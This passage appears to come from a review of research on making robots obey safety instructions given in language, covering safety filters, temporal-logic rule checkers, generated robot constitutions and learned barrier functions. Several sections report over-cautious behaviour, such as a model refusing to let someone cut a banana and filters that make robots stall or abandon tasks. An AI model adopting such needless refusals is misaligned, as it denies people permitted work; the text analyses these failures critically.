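Faster computers will shorten the 3 seconds, but other delays remain. In the system built by Ravichandran and colleagues, each answer from the vision-language model took 4.1 seconds, and two of the 60 simulated runs failed because the model identified the hazard too late. A smaller version of the model took 2.2 seconds, but on a set of test pictures it was right 75% of the time instead of 88%. A different model that reasons at length before answering took 26.6 seconds and was also right 75% of the time.

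### Speed limits and vague requests

Much of what people ask of a robot has nothing to do with forbidden areas. A nurse may want it to be quiet around a patient's bed, and a parent may be happy for it to pass the cot as long as it goes slowly. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, designed a system for a wider range of requests, which they divide into three classes:

- *Spatial exclusion* keeps the robot out of a place, from underneath something, or at a distance from it, as in "do not go beneath tables".
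- *Kinematic modulation* limits how the robot moves, as in "reduce speed near the sofa".
- *Abstract intent* is advice that needs interpreting, as in "be extra careful near stairs".

A large language model, GPT-4o, translates each sentence into a form with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. It has to turn even vague advice, such as "be extra careful near stairs", into a distance and a speed. A person can read the form and check it, which is much harder with a learned value function. But the form has no field for order, so it can't express a rule such as "close the gate before you cross the yard".

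A second stage finds the object. One vision model responds to words but draws blurry outlines, and another draws sharp outlines without identifying the objects. The software keeps the sharp outlines that overlap enough with the blurry ones, then builds a three-dimensional record of the object as the robot moves around it. This lets the robot distinguish the floor under a table from the table itself.

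Each completed form then becomes a margin like $g$ above. For a forbidden area, the margin is the distance to its edge. For advice that combines a place and a speed, the robot is in violation only if it is both too close and too fast. Suppose the coffee robot should go no faster than 0.3 m/s within a metre of the child. Leaving out the turning speed, with distance $d$ and speed $v$,

$$
g = \max\{\, d - 1,\; 0.3 - v \,\}
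$$

When the robot is 0.6 m from the child and moving at 0.5 m/s, both terms are negative, and so is the margin. If the robot slows to 0.2 m/s, the second term becomes 0.1 and the state is allowed, even though the child is just as close. When several instructions apply, the lowest margin determines whether a state is allowed.

Feng and colleagues also replaced the filter. Reachability analysis takes seconds to handle a new constraint because it computes a value for every state in advance. Their predictive filter starts only from the present state. It generates 50 random sequences of movements, simulates each a short way into the future and scores it by its smallest safety margin. It then tries variations on the best one. If the robot's intended movement leads to a future with enough margin, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the robot takes the first step of the safest sequence found. A gentler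 version picks the permitted movement closest to the intended one, and gave smoother changes of speed. The two versions took 2 and 10 milliseconds per decision on average.

The drawback is that the filter has no formal guarantee. It may miss a safe sequence by chance, and it cannot detect a trap beyond the end of its short simulation. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little for a robot that can brake hard. At their simulated top speed of 1.5 m/s, with braking at 3 m/s², the robot stops within half a second and about 38 cm, so it does not need to react yet to danger further away. The argument is sound for an empty robot on a dry floor, but a robot that has to brake gently because it is carrying a full cup would need a much longer simulation.

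### Obeying the rule and not arriving

Feng and colleagues tested 22 instructions or combinations of instructions in simulated homes, gardens and halls. They ran each test five times, and each run ended after 35 seconds.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Runs | Obeyed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | "Avoid rugs" | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Don't go beneath | "Avoid going beneath the table" | 25 | 100% | 8% |
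| Keep a distance | "Stay away from chairs" | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| Slow down | "Move slowly near the sofa" | 30 | 93% | 3% |
| Two at once | Avoid the table, and move slowly on the carpet | 15 | 93% | 20% |
| Vague advice | "Be extra careful near stairs" | 10 | 100% | 40% |

The robot disobeyed in 3 of the 110 runs and ran out of time in 14. When the advice was vague, it never broke the rule but completed only six in ten runs. The obedience score doesn't penalize unfinished runs, so a robot that stood still for 35 seconds would score 100% on every row.

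The robot ran out of time in two ways. In the first, it marked too much floor as forbidden and blocked its own route. For example, a robot 50 cm across can get past a rug that covers half the width of a 1.2 m hallway, because 60 cm of floor is free. If the vision model overestimates the rug's width by 15 cm, only 45 cm is left, and the robot waits in front of a gap it could have used.

In the second, the map is good enough but the filter keeps overriding the planner. The planner steers the robot towards the goal while the filter steers it away from the danger, so the robot may go back and forth or stop. The backup action is chosen only for the largest safety margin, so it doesn't tend to move the robot towards the goal. Feng and colleagues reduce the conflict by giving the planner the spoken constraints as well, so that it looks for a route that obeys them. Even so, the filter caused about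 as many of the delays as perception did.

Feng and colleagues also ran the approach of Santos and colleagues in the same scenes. It obeyed "stay out" instructions in 70% of runs, and in 45% it ran out of time because its rectangles covered too much floor. It obeyed "beneath" instructions in 96% of runs, largely because projecting the rectangle around a tree onto the ground happens to cover the area under the branches. The comparison is not entirely fair to the older system, because Feng and colleagues chose the tasks and replaced the system's filter with their own, so they tested its perception rather than the whole system.

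All these simulations had noise-free cameras and a robot that always knew exactly where it was. In a real, cluttered office, a TurtleBot 2 (a low wheeled robot) was told "Don't go under the standing desk". It obeyed and reached its goal despite reflections from monitors and some drift in its estimate of its own position. The version with only a collision filter tried to go under the desk, and the adapted older system ran out of time. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one instruction in one office.

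### Whose sentences were they?

Feng and colleagues tested the translation step separately, with 12 instructions and five attempts at each. GPT-4o filled in the form correctly without further help in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. It never silently produced a wrong constraint, which is the most worrying error because the owner would have no reason to watch the robot. With only 60 attempts, though, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 5%, and five repeats of 12 instructions are weaker evidence than 60 different instructions would be.

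A bigger problem with both navigation studies is that the researchers wrote the commands themselves, and no outside users took part. People who know how a system works tend to name one visible object and say one thing at a time. A worried parent might say "not there, he's just got down", which names no object, and the robot would have to work out who "he" is.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested corrections from people outside the research team on a related problem. Twelve participants from a university pool watched a simulated robot arm follow the wrong path, saw the path it should have taken, and corrected it in their own words. By the end of the sequence, the system had learned the intended preferences even though the feedback was imprecise, while competing methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. But the study concerned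 preferences about how to do a task and had no safety filter. The participants were also told what to want, and they had more time to think than someone shouting at a robot would have.

### When nobody says anything

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, by Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, describes a robot arm that works out semantic constraints for itself, without a spoken warning. Cameras build a labelled three-dimensional map of the table. For each object on the table, the software queries GPT-4o on whether it is unsafe to hold the item in the robot's hand above, under or around that object, whether the arm should take extra care nearby, and whether the hand may rotate. If the robot is holding a cup of water and there is a laptop on the table, the arm must approach the laptop cautiously, stay out of the space above it and keep the cup upright. None of these restrictions apply if the robot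 is holding a dry sponge.

To forbid the space above the laptop, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and treats it as solid. The closer the arm gets to the boundary, the more slowly the filter lets it approach. If $h$ is the margin, an ordinary constraint lets $h$ shrink at a rate of up to $h^2$, and one that calls for caution lets it shrink at up to a quarter of that rate.

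The researchers checked the language model's answers against a set of more than 50 constraints they had written. When asked for all the constraints at once, the model found 78% of them, but only 29% of the constraints it gave were correct. When asked about one object and one relationship at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its constraints were correct. The other 40% were unnecessary prohibitions, which make the robot over-conservative, whereas a missed prohibition allows harm. High precision therefore doesn't indicate safety here, as it did when crowd workers approved hints. The researchers also adjusted their questions until the answers on this set were good enough, so the results might well be worse in a new kitchen.

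In 40 trials with a person steering the arm remotely, the full filter let through no violations. When the arm carried water near a stack of books, a filter that prevented only collisions left it in violation 65% of the time. The full filter's result shows that it enforced its constraints, but not that they were the right ones, because the system had generated them itself. In a small comparison of people collecting training data for the robot, those with the filter completed 132 tasks an hour, against 120 without it, and the time in violation fell from 5% to zero. A filter that prevents spills may let people work faster because they have less to watch, though the difference in speed could easily be due to chance.

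Ravichandran and colleagues made a similar comparison with a ground robot. In simulation, their system succeeded in 95.0% of runs when it inferred rules from what it saw and 98.3% when it was told the true constraints. It succeeded in 55.0% when it used generic rules that a language model had written before the robot saw the place. So for public hazards such as traffic cones, telling a robot the constraints adds little if it can infer them from what it sees.

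A language model can infer that water damages laptops because many people have written about it, but it can't infer the rule about the pale rug because nobody has written about this owner and this rug. Inference also fails when the danger depends on a connection that the model misses. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm stays well clear of the pitcher but pulls it off the table by the cord. If the robot can't see where the cord goes, they would have it look from another angle or ask the user first. A person in the room could prevent the accident with a one-sentence warning if the robot had a way to use it.

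### Spoken limits for robot arms

The five-field form has no obvious place for the lamp cord. This is typical of tasks that involve handling objects, because things tip, spill and drag each other along, so the failure set is rarely just an area of floor. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user give the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid instead of describing it in words. The robot measures how similar its present situation is to the picture and uses a learned model to predict where its next actions would lead. This suits failures that are easy to photograph and hard to describe, but the user needs a picture of the accident.

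Tabbara and colleagues kept language as the input and tried to train one filter for many sentences. They trained a neural network to estimate the value function from the camera pictures, the arm's position and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A new sentence then requires only running the network, not recomputing the value function. Because the network's learned estimate replaces the exact calculation, the filter loses the guarantee that came with it.

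In simulation, the filter reduced collisions but also made the robot arm worse at its tasks. When the arm had to place a block in a goal area, it hit a forbidden object in 76% of 50 scenes without the filter and in 46% with it, but its success in placing the block fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped up fell from 62% to about 6%. More accurate perception would not prevent all of the collisions, because the arm still hit a forbidden object in 46% of the placing scenes when the researchers gave the filter the exact position of every object.

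The filter reduced contact with objects that the sentence had told the robot to avoid. When the planner steered the arm straight at an object, the arm touched it in 74% of runs if the sentence had not mentioned it and in 26% if the sentence had forbidden it. For objects that were not in the training data, the figures were 60% and 52%, so most of the difference disappeared. Homes are full of objects that no training set contains, so the approach does not yet look ready for household use.

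Training the network also requires labels for which states count as failures. Tabbara and colleagues used distances from the simulator to label them, but such distances don't exist for a spill or a wobbling stack. They also tested whether vision-language models could provide the labels instead, showing 11 models 250 pictures of failures and 250 of harmless moments. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labelled 95.2% of the harmless moments but only 56.4% of the failures. Another model caught 85.6% of the failures but also labelled nearly two thirds of the harmless moments as failures.

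In one of their tests, the filter received an instruction to grasp a cube of a certain colour when the only object of that colour was a cylinder. In 64% of runs the arm went only for the right blocks in the right order, so it was apparently going by colour when the shape was wrong. If an owner says "keep away from the blue vase" and the only blue thing on the shelf is a jug, they probably mean the jug. But the vase may instead be hidden from the camera behind the jug.

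## Written rules that check a robot's plan

Many household rules require actions to happen in a certain order, such as closing the gate before crossing the yard. The five-field form of Feng and colleagues cannot express these rules. A safety filter that checks only the robot's current position can't enforce them either, because its position in the yard doesn't show whether it closed the gate first.

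*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that checks each action a robot proposes, together with everything the robot has done so far, against a set of rules, and blocks any action that would break one. The program is designed for robots whose planner is a large language model, which proposes one action at a time, such as "walk to kitchen". The software translates the rules from English into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when.

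### Always, never and until

The logic is built from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". If $p$ and $q$ are two of them, then:

- *always* $p$, written $G\,p$, means that $p$ is true at every step from now on;
- *never* $p$ is the same as always not $p$, or $G\,\neg p$;
- *eventually* $p$, written $F\,p$, means that $p$ is true now or at some later step;
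- $p$ *until* $q$ means that $p$ is true at every step before $q$ becomes true.

The strong version of "until", $p\,U\,q$, means that $p$ stays true until $q$ happens, and that $q$ does eventually happen. The weak version, $p\,W\,q$, also allows $q$ never to happen, as long as $p$ stays true forever.

Take the rule "do not enter the kitchen until the stove is off". If $k$ means that the robot is in the kitchen and $f$ that the stove is off, the rule becomes

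$$
\neg k \;\; W \;\; f
$$

The weak version is the right one here because, under the strong one, a robot that stayed in the living room all day would break the rule if nobody ever turned off the stove.

Suppose the stove is on, the robot is in the hallway, and its plan is to take a cup from the living room to the kitchen sink.

| Step | Action | In the kitchen? | Stove off? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
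| 1 | Walk to the living room | no | no | waiting |
| 2 | Pick up the cup | no | no | waiting |
| 3 | Walk to the kitchen | yes | no | broken |
| 4 | Put the cup in the sink | yes | no | broken |
| 5 | Walk to the living room | no | no | broken |

To check the plan, the software only has to track whether the rule is "waiting", "satisfied" or "broken". Engineers call such a tracker an automaton. The rule starts as "waiting". It becomes permanently "satisfied" as soon as the stove is off, or permanently "broken" if the robot is in the kitchen before then. The chip would therefore allow steps 1 and 2 and block step 3. If the stove had a switch in the hallway, the robot could turn the stove off at step 3, enter the kitchen at step 4 and put the cup in the sink at step 5, and this plan would pass.

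But the formula also lets the robot return to the kitchen an hour later, while somebody is frying onions, because the stove has already been off once. An owner who worries about hot pans probably meant $G(k \rightarrow f)$, which requires the stove to be off whenever the robot is in the kitchen. Both formulas block the first plan and pass the second, so testing them on these two plans would not show which one the owner meant.

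### From a sentence to a formula

Yang and colleagues translate each sentence into a formula in three stages. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to things or places, and software matches each phrase to the closest entry in a fixed list. GPT-4 then translates the sentence with letters in place of the objects, guided by 21 worked examples in its prompt. Finally, the software puts the objects back and joins all the formulas with "and".

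Errors can enter at each stage. In the paper's illustration, a rule about putting fish in the fridge becomes a formula about salmon in the freezer. One of the 21 examples looks reversed. It pairs "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that forbids picking up A until the robot is at B. A robot following that formula could go to B without A, which the sentence forbids. People who know the logic well wrote these examples, so we can hardly expect a household to spot such a mistake.

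For this reason, someone who can read the logic checks every formula before the robot uses it. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experts found checking a formula easier than writing one.

When the chip blocks an action, a language model explains which rule the action would have broken, and the planner tries again with the explanation in its prompt. In one example with ten rules, the chip stopped the planner from picking up a book because the coffee machine had to be on first. When the planner later declared the task finished, the chip rejected that too, because putting the book on the shelf meant the robot still had to visit the television and put the mail on the office table. The chip can therefore require actions as well as forbid them, unlike a filter that only keeps a robot out of certain places.

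### What happens as rules accumulate

The main tests used 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, and applied one to five rules at a time. One set of rules covered only which rooms the robot entered and in what order. The other also covered objects, and each home had about 105 of them. The prompt included a correct list of actions for each task, so the difficulty came mainly from the rules.

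| System | Rooms: finished | Rooms: obeyed | Objects: finished | Objects: obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety chip, translation unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, translation checked | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

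With the rules in its prompt, the planner finished every task but broke a rule in 44% of the runs. More careful wording hardly helped, so vague English was apparently not the main problem. With the chip and unchecked formulas, the robot followed the rules far more often but finished fewer tasks, because a wrong formula can forbid something the task requires.

Once the formula was correct, the test's design nearly guaranteed the 100% result. A run counted as unsafe if the robot entered a state that the automaton marks as invalid, and the chip uses the same automaton to block exactly those states. The simulator also gave the chip the true position and condition of everything. The unchecked results are more informative because they include the translation errors that a real user would face.

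Yang and colleagues then tested Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules in an indoor area with 23 objects and landmarks. They added a third system, Code as Policies, in which a language model writes the whole plan as a program. With the chip and checked formulas, the robot again followed the rules in every run and finished 98% of the runs. With the rules in the planner's prompt instead, it followed them in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five. With Code as Policies, that rate fell from 70% to 40%.

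As with the household hazards that Farag and colleagues tested, some decline is expected because each added rule is another one the planner can break. If all rules were equally hard, a planner that obeyed every rule in 75% of runs with one to four rules would do so in about 40% of runs with six to ten. The observed rate fell further, to zero. Yang and colleagues think that long lists distract the model, which is plausible, but they tested only two tasks, ran each twice, and added the rules cumulatively. A single difficult rule added sixth could have caused every later run to fail.

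They also gave the robot three tasks that contradicted its rules. The chip stopped the robot before it broke a rule, while the other two systems tried to complete the tasks anyway.

The language model dates from 2023, and newer ones may well handle longer lists. Two other limits would remain with a newer model. First, the experts wrote all the rules, and many had nothing to do with danger. For instance, if the robot visited the lamp, it had to visit the television afterwards. The tests are therefore evidence that the plans followed the rules, not that they caused less harm. Second, the chip treats "walk to kitchen" as one step, so it can't check whether the route crosses the owner's rug. A robot would still need lower-level limits on where it goes and how fast it moves.

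### Turning a preference into settings

Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, use a written instruction quite differently. Their example is "Hand me the screwdriver", with a request that the handle point towards the person. From this, a language model produces three things:

- a task plan, such as picking up the screwdriver and handing it over;
- a short piece of Python code that scores each possible movement from 0 to 1 according to how well it fits the preference;
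- settings for the safety controller, the layer that limits the arm's speed and force near people.

The planner then looks for the movements that maximize

$$
\prod_{t} F_t \, Q_t
$$

where $F_t$ is the preference score at step $t$ and $Q_t$ is the estimated probability that the robot can carry out the step. Earlier methods mostly added such terms together. Suppose one handover is 90% likely to work but scores 0.1 on preference, and another scores 0.5 on both. Their sums are equal, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so this planner chooses the second. A plan that ignores the person completely scores zero however reliable it is.

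The model only chooses among safety controller modes that engineers have already designed. One guarantees that the arm stops before it touches anyone, a second allows slow contact, and a third keeps contact forces low. A wrong choice could allow contact that the person did not want, but it could not remove every limit.

Eighteen people, 16 of them with experience in robotics, tried the handover with a real robot arm. Fifteen (83%) agreed that the system integrated their preferences into the robot's plan, and 17 (94%) preferred it to a baseline that considered only whether the task would succeed. The researchers wrote the instruction about the handle for those comparisons. When participants gave their own instructions, 12 of the 18 liked the result better than the researchers' version.

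The 83% measures whether people thought the robot had considered what they wanted, not whether they were less likely to get hurt. The safety controller protected everyone throughout. The figure is also weak evidence about the model's choice of safety settings, because participants picked a mode themselves before the handovers. Half chose the intermediate mode, half chose the expert mode and nobody chose the slowest, though nursing-home residents might choose differently. The baseline did not try to turn the handle towards anyone, so it would have been surprising if people had preferred it.

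In simulation, the generated code ran in all 45 trials, but the system handled vague wording, such as "as far left of the table as possible", poorly. Thumm and colleagues warn that when a request is unlike the examples in the prompt, the model tends to make up a preference instead of leaving the code empty. The model took 29 seconds on average to respond, so the method suits instructions given in advance rather than warnings.

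### Constitutions for robots

A robot constitution is a list of plain-language rules that a model reads as written before it judges an instruction. For *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had AI models write the rules because the team wanted to cover far more situations than people would think of.

The process starts with an ordinary photograph from a home or office. One model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and another edits the picture. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and a rule against the bad ones. For example, a picture with a chainsaw on the table led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Software then assembles a constitution by going through the rules and keeping each one only if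 it adds something and does not conflict with the rules already kept.

The researchers can then use a model to amend a rule automatically. The model generates a case in which following the rule would be wrong, and changes the rule to allow for it. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot following it could not perform life-saving surgery. The amended rule is to minimize harm.

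The ASIMOV benchmark tests the constitutions with questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. The questions are based on edited photographs, dilemmas from science fiction and hospital injury reports. A constitution's score is the percentage of answers that match human judgments.

| Constitution | Who wrote it | Normal | Average of two modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6% | 58.6% |
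| Three Laws of Robotics | Asimov | 85.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles | Anthropic, an AI company | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| 128 rules | AI model | 85.6% | 74.5% |
| 128 rules, amended ten times | AI model | 87.7% | 84.3% |

Half of the paper's headline figure of 84.3% comes from a mode in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution. Detailed rules help most in that mode, because a model can apply "do not leave the fenced area" without any idea of what is good. In normal use, the best generated constitution beats Anthropic's nine principles by only 1.3 points. That gap could be chance with only about 1,140 human judgments to compare against, particularly since the winner was the best of 339 constitutions scored on the same questions. Amendments don't always help. Ten rounds of them lowered the score for Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5%.

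The winning text is also about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues claim that people can read and edit constitutions, which they count as an advantage, but few households would do that with a document this long. So generated rules are a good way to find situations that nobody had thought of, but there is only weak evidence that they guide a robot better than nine sensible sentences.

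In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. The rule was reasonable and the model had read it correctly, but most people would see at once that it wasn't meant for bananas.

### How well models follow a written limit

The first ASIMOV benchmark mostly tests judgment about what is harmful. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version that also tests whether a model follows a written limit it has just been given. In one example, each of the robot's arms can carry 10 kg, and the robot must use both arms for anything heavier, up to 20 kg. The model is given these limits and a picture, and has to point to the objects the robot may lift.

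GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each identified the most likely injury in more than 90% of written scenarios. But on the 164 pictures with limits, the models tested broke the limits between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Limits that depended on the gripper's shape or type caused the most errors for the best models. Every picture contained a forbidden object, and the score counts only the forbidden objects a model points to, so a model that pointed to nothing would get a perfect score.

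Training helped a good deal. Jindal and colleagues used 200 further examples to teach a robotics model to list every object, mark each as allowed or not, and only then answer. The trained model broke fewer rules than any other model. Its pointing accuracy did not change significantly, so apparently it had not just become more cautious.

Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that it tests, among other things, whether a model flags an impossible task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, published with it, claims significant gains in following safety instructions for the company's new robotics model, but these are Google's own results. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that a further addition in November tests resistance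 to prompts designed to get round a robot's safeguards.

Higher scores would not show whether a particular robot is safe in a particular home. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, notes that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify a whole system or establish what a robot may do at a given site. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that scores whether real robots do what real users intend over repeated sessions.

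### An exact check or the original words

Translating a rule into logic allows a plan to be checked against it exactly, but the translation may be wrong. Leaving the rule in plain text keeps the owner's words, but nothing guarantees that the model will apply them. The VirtualHome results compare the two fairly directly, since the same language model worked with the same rules in both forms. Even with unchecked translations, the chip kept the robot within the rules much more often than the prompt did. For rules about order, strictly enforcing an imperfect translation therefore seems better than leaving the rules in plain text, although the robot finishes fewer tasks.

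That comparison favours logic in one respect, because experts chose rules that could be written as formulas. "Don't rush my grandfather" has no obvious formula. The chip recognizes seven kinds of fact, such as whether something is open or switched on, but not whether someone is being rushed. A model that reads the sentence could at least slow the robot down when the grandfather reaches for his stick. Such an approximate rule is more useful here than none, even though the model might also slow the robot down for a visitor who is only looking for his keys.

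Logic also would not have prevented most of the errors in the pictures with weight limits. "Never lift more than 20 kg" is easy to write as a formula, but software still has to estimate from a picture whether a box weighs more than that. Yang and colleagues assume that such information is always correct. If the robot misidentifies a glowing stove as cold, the chip will approve the walk into the kitchen.

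A robot could combine formulas for rules about order, plain text for advice that needs judgment, and a controller with fixed limits underneath both, as in Text2Interaction. *LEASH* (2026) describes a related design in which three gates around a planner all apply the same safety policy. The controller matters most when the other layers fail, and a language model is a poor substitute for it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that its models' ability to stop when a person comes near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

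The expert who checks the formulas is harder to replace, because most homes have nobody who can read temporal logic. Yang and colleagues suggest a dialogue in which the robot confirms each rule with an untrained user, but did not build one. The dialogue would probably work better with examples than with formulas, like the menu interface of Mandel and colleagues, which showed people which situations their rule included. Most owners could say whether the robot may come back into the kitchen after someone has turned the stove on again, and their answer would show which of the two formulas they meant.

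## Showing a robot what is too close

*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes SECURE, a system that uses demonstrations to learn safety limits, such as how close a robot arm may come to a person or how far it may tilt a full cup. SECURE also learns how to do the task from demonstrations, so the same person teaches the robot what to do and what to avoid.

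In one user study, a robot arm put a cup of coffee on a table while a person reached for a book beside it. Each participant first guided the robot arm through the task by hand. The robot then replayed the movement and paused at four points. At each pause, the participant moved their own arm around the motionless robot to show which positions were safe and which were too close, and tilted the cup to show which angles were acceptable. The session took less than an hour and produced about 2,500 safe and 2,500 unsafe states per person.

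Guiding a robot arm by hand seems easy to learn. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice to feel confident with it than with two kinds of remote control.

### Nearly dangerous states

A robot would normally need examples of failure to learn a failure set, but people should not have to scald themselves to provide them. SECURE therefore has people provide examples of nearly dangerous states, which the robot must pass through before it can reach a dangerous one. These states form a shell around the person's arm, so a robot that stays outside the shell cannot touch the arm.

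This works only if the shell has no gaps. A participant who shows positions above and beside the cup but forgets the space underneath leaves a gap that the software has to fill by guessing. The shell also needs some thickness. The arm received five commands a second, so at 0.5 m/s it would move 10 cm between commands and could cross a thinner shell in a single step.

Each person decides what counts as nearly dangerous. If someone marks 40 cm as too close, SECURE will treat it that way, even though contact is unlikely at that distance.

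### A number for every state

The filter uses a control barrier function, $h$, which assigns a number to each state. It has to meet three conditions:

1. $h(s) \ge 0$ for every safe state.
2. $h(s) < 0$ for every nearly dangerous state.
3. From any state where $h(s) \ge 0$, the robot's action leads to a next state $s'$ such that

$$
\frac{h(s') - h(s)}{\Delta t} + \alpha(h(s)) \ge 0
$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$.

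The third condition limits how fast the arm may approach the boundary, so that it doesn't get there too fast to stop. Suppose $h$ is the arm's distance to the boundary in metres and $\alpha(h) = h$. The arm may then approach at up to 40 cm/s when it is 40 cm away, but only 10 cm/s when it is 10 cm away. At the boundary, it may not move any further in that direction.

The value function that Santos and colleagues compute plays a similar role, but it requires a known failure set and a long calculation. A barrier function can be any function that meets the conditions, so a neural network can learn one from examples. The guarantee holds only if the conditions are met everywhere, including in states that nobody demonstrated. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore claim empirical assurances, not absolute guarantees.

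They train the network by minimizing this loss:

$$
L = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{safe}} \max(-h(s),\, 0) \;+ \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{nearly dangerous}} \max(h(s),\, 0)
$$

If the network wrongly gives a safe state a value of −0.2, that adds 0.2 to the loss, and if it gives a nearly dangerous state 0.1, that adds 0.1. States with the right sign add nothing. As printed, the formula also gives a loss of zero to a network that outputs 0 everywhere, even though that network breaks the second condition. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) avoids this by requiring the value for each state to be on the right side of zero by a set margin.

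The loss covers only the first two conditions. SECURE leaves the third to the filter, because training the network and the task policy together worked badly. In a simulated driving test, 77.7% of runs were dangerous with joint training, compared with 3.3% with SECURE. The researchers think joint training did worse because the policy had to adapt to a function that kept changing.

### Choosing an action that still serves the coffee

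The task policy produces a range of possible actions centred on the one it favours. The filter works as follows:

1. It samples a batch of actions from this range, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those that meet the third condition.
2. If more than 10% of the batch passes, it averages the safe actions and checks the result.
3. If the average is unsafe, it takes the safe action closest to the average.
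4. If too few actions pass, it widens the range and samples again.

Averaging the safe actions keeps the robot close to the task policy's action, while a safe action picked at random might carry the cup to one side. But the average can be unsafe. If the arm can pass to the left or right of somebody's elbow, the average of the two paths goes straight into it.

In step 4 the filter widens the range mainly along the directions that lead to danger. If the arm is heading straight for a hand, the wider range includes actions that slow the arm down or back it away. The centre of the range doesn't move, so the robot still tries to deliver the coffee. In the driving test, the share of dangerous runs was about 18 percentage points higher when the filter picked a safe action at random, and 68 points higher without the widening step.

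### Fewer dangerous runs

Yang, Chen and colleagues compared SECURE with AIRL, an existing method that has no safety filter. AIRL learns a task from demonstrations by training a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

| Test | Finished: AIRL | Finished: SECURE | Dangerous: AIRL | Dangerous: SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving among 16 other cars | 46.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
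| Simulated pushing of a top-heavy block | 52.9% | 96.6% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Real arm cutting tofu near a person | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The fall in dangerous driving runs is far too large to be chance, but the car also became too cautious. At least 46% of SECURE's runs were neither dangerous nor successful. In a separate check, the learned function was clearly over-conservative, labelling 39% of safe driving states as unsafe. In the block test, caution helped the robot succeed, because a block that falls over can't reach its target.

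No outside users took part in these three tests. Software labelled the driving states by distance, and the researchers gave the demonstrations for the knife task. In five of those demonstrations the robot waited for a person's arm to move away, yet AIRL ignored the arm in every run. Eight of its runs were still counted as finished because the score measures only whether the robot cut the tofu. The abstract reports that SECURE improved task completion by 12.5%, which is one extra run. SECURE's zero contacts in ten runs is encouraging, but a true contact rate of 26% would produce that result about one time in 20.

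### Twelve people and four versions

The coffee study tested whether personal limits help. The researchers trained a task policy on each participant's own demonstrations and another on everyone's, and did the same for the limits. Each of the 12 participants worked beside the robot for three runs with each of the four combinations, and rated it after every run.

| Task policy | Limits | Task (of 105) | Safety (of 42) | Perceived safety (of 42) |
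|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own | Pooled | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Pooled | Own | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, so we can't tell from them whether personal or pooled limits are better. A person's own limits scored highest on all three scales when combined with a pooled task policy, and Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest that this may show the value of personal limits. But the same limits scored lowest on all three when combined with the person's own task policy. Averaged over the two task policies, pooled limits scored slightly higher on both safety scales (34.3 against 33.4, and 35.6 against 34.8).

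The comments are more favourable to personal limits. One participant said the robot with their own limits behaved "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". With pooled limits, one participant complained that the robot was overly safe and another that it seemed to aim the cup at their face. One would expect both complaints from a compromise between people who want different distances, but the second may have another cause. The camera system tracked only the wrist and elbow and drew a cylinder around the forearm, so nobody's demonstrations could have taught the robot to keep the cup away from a face.

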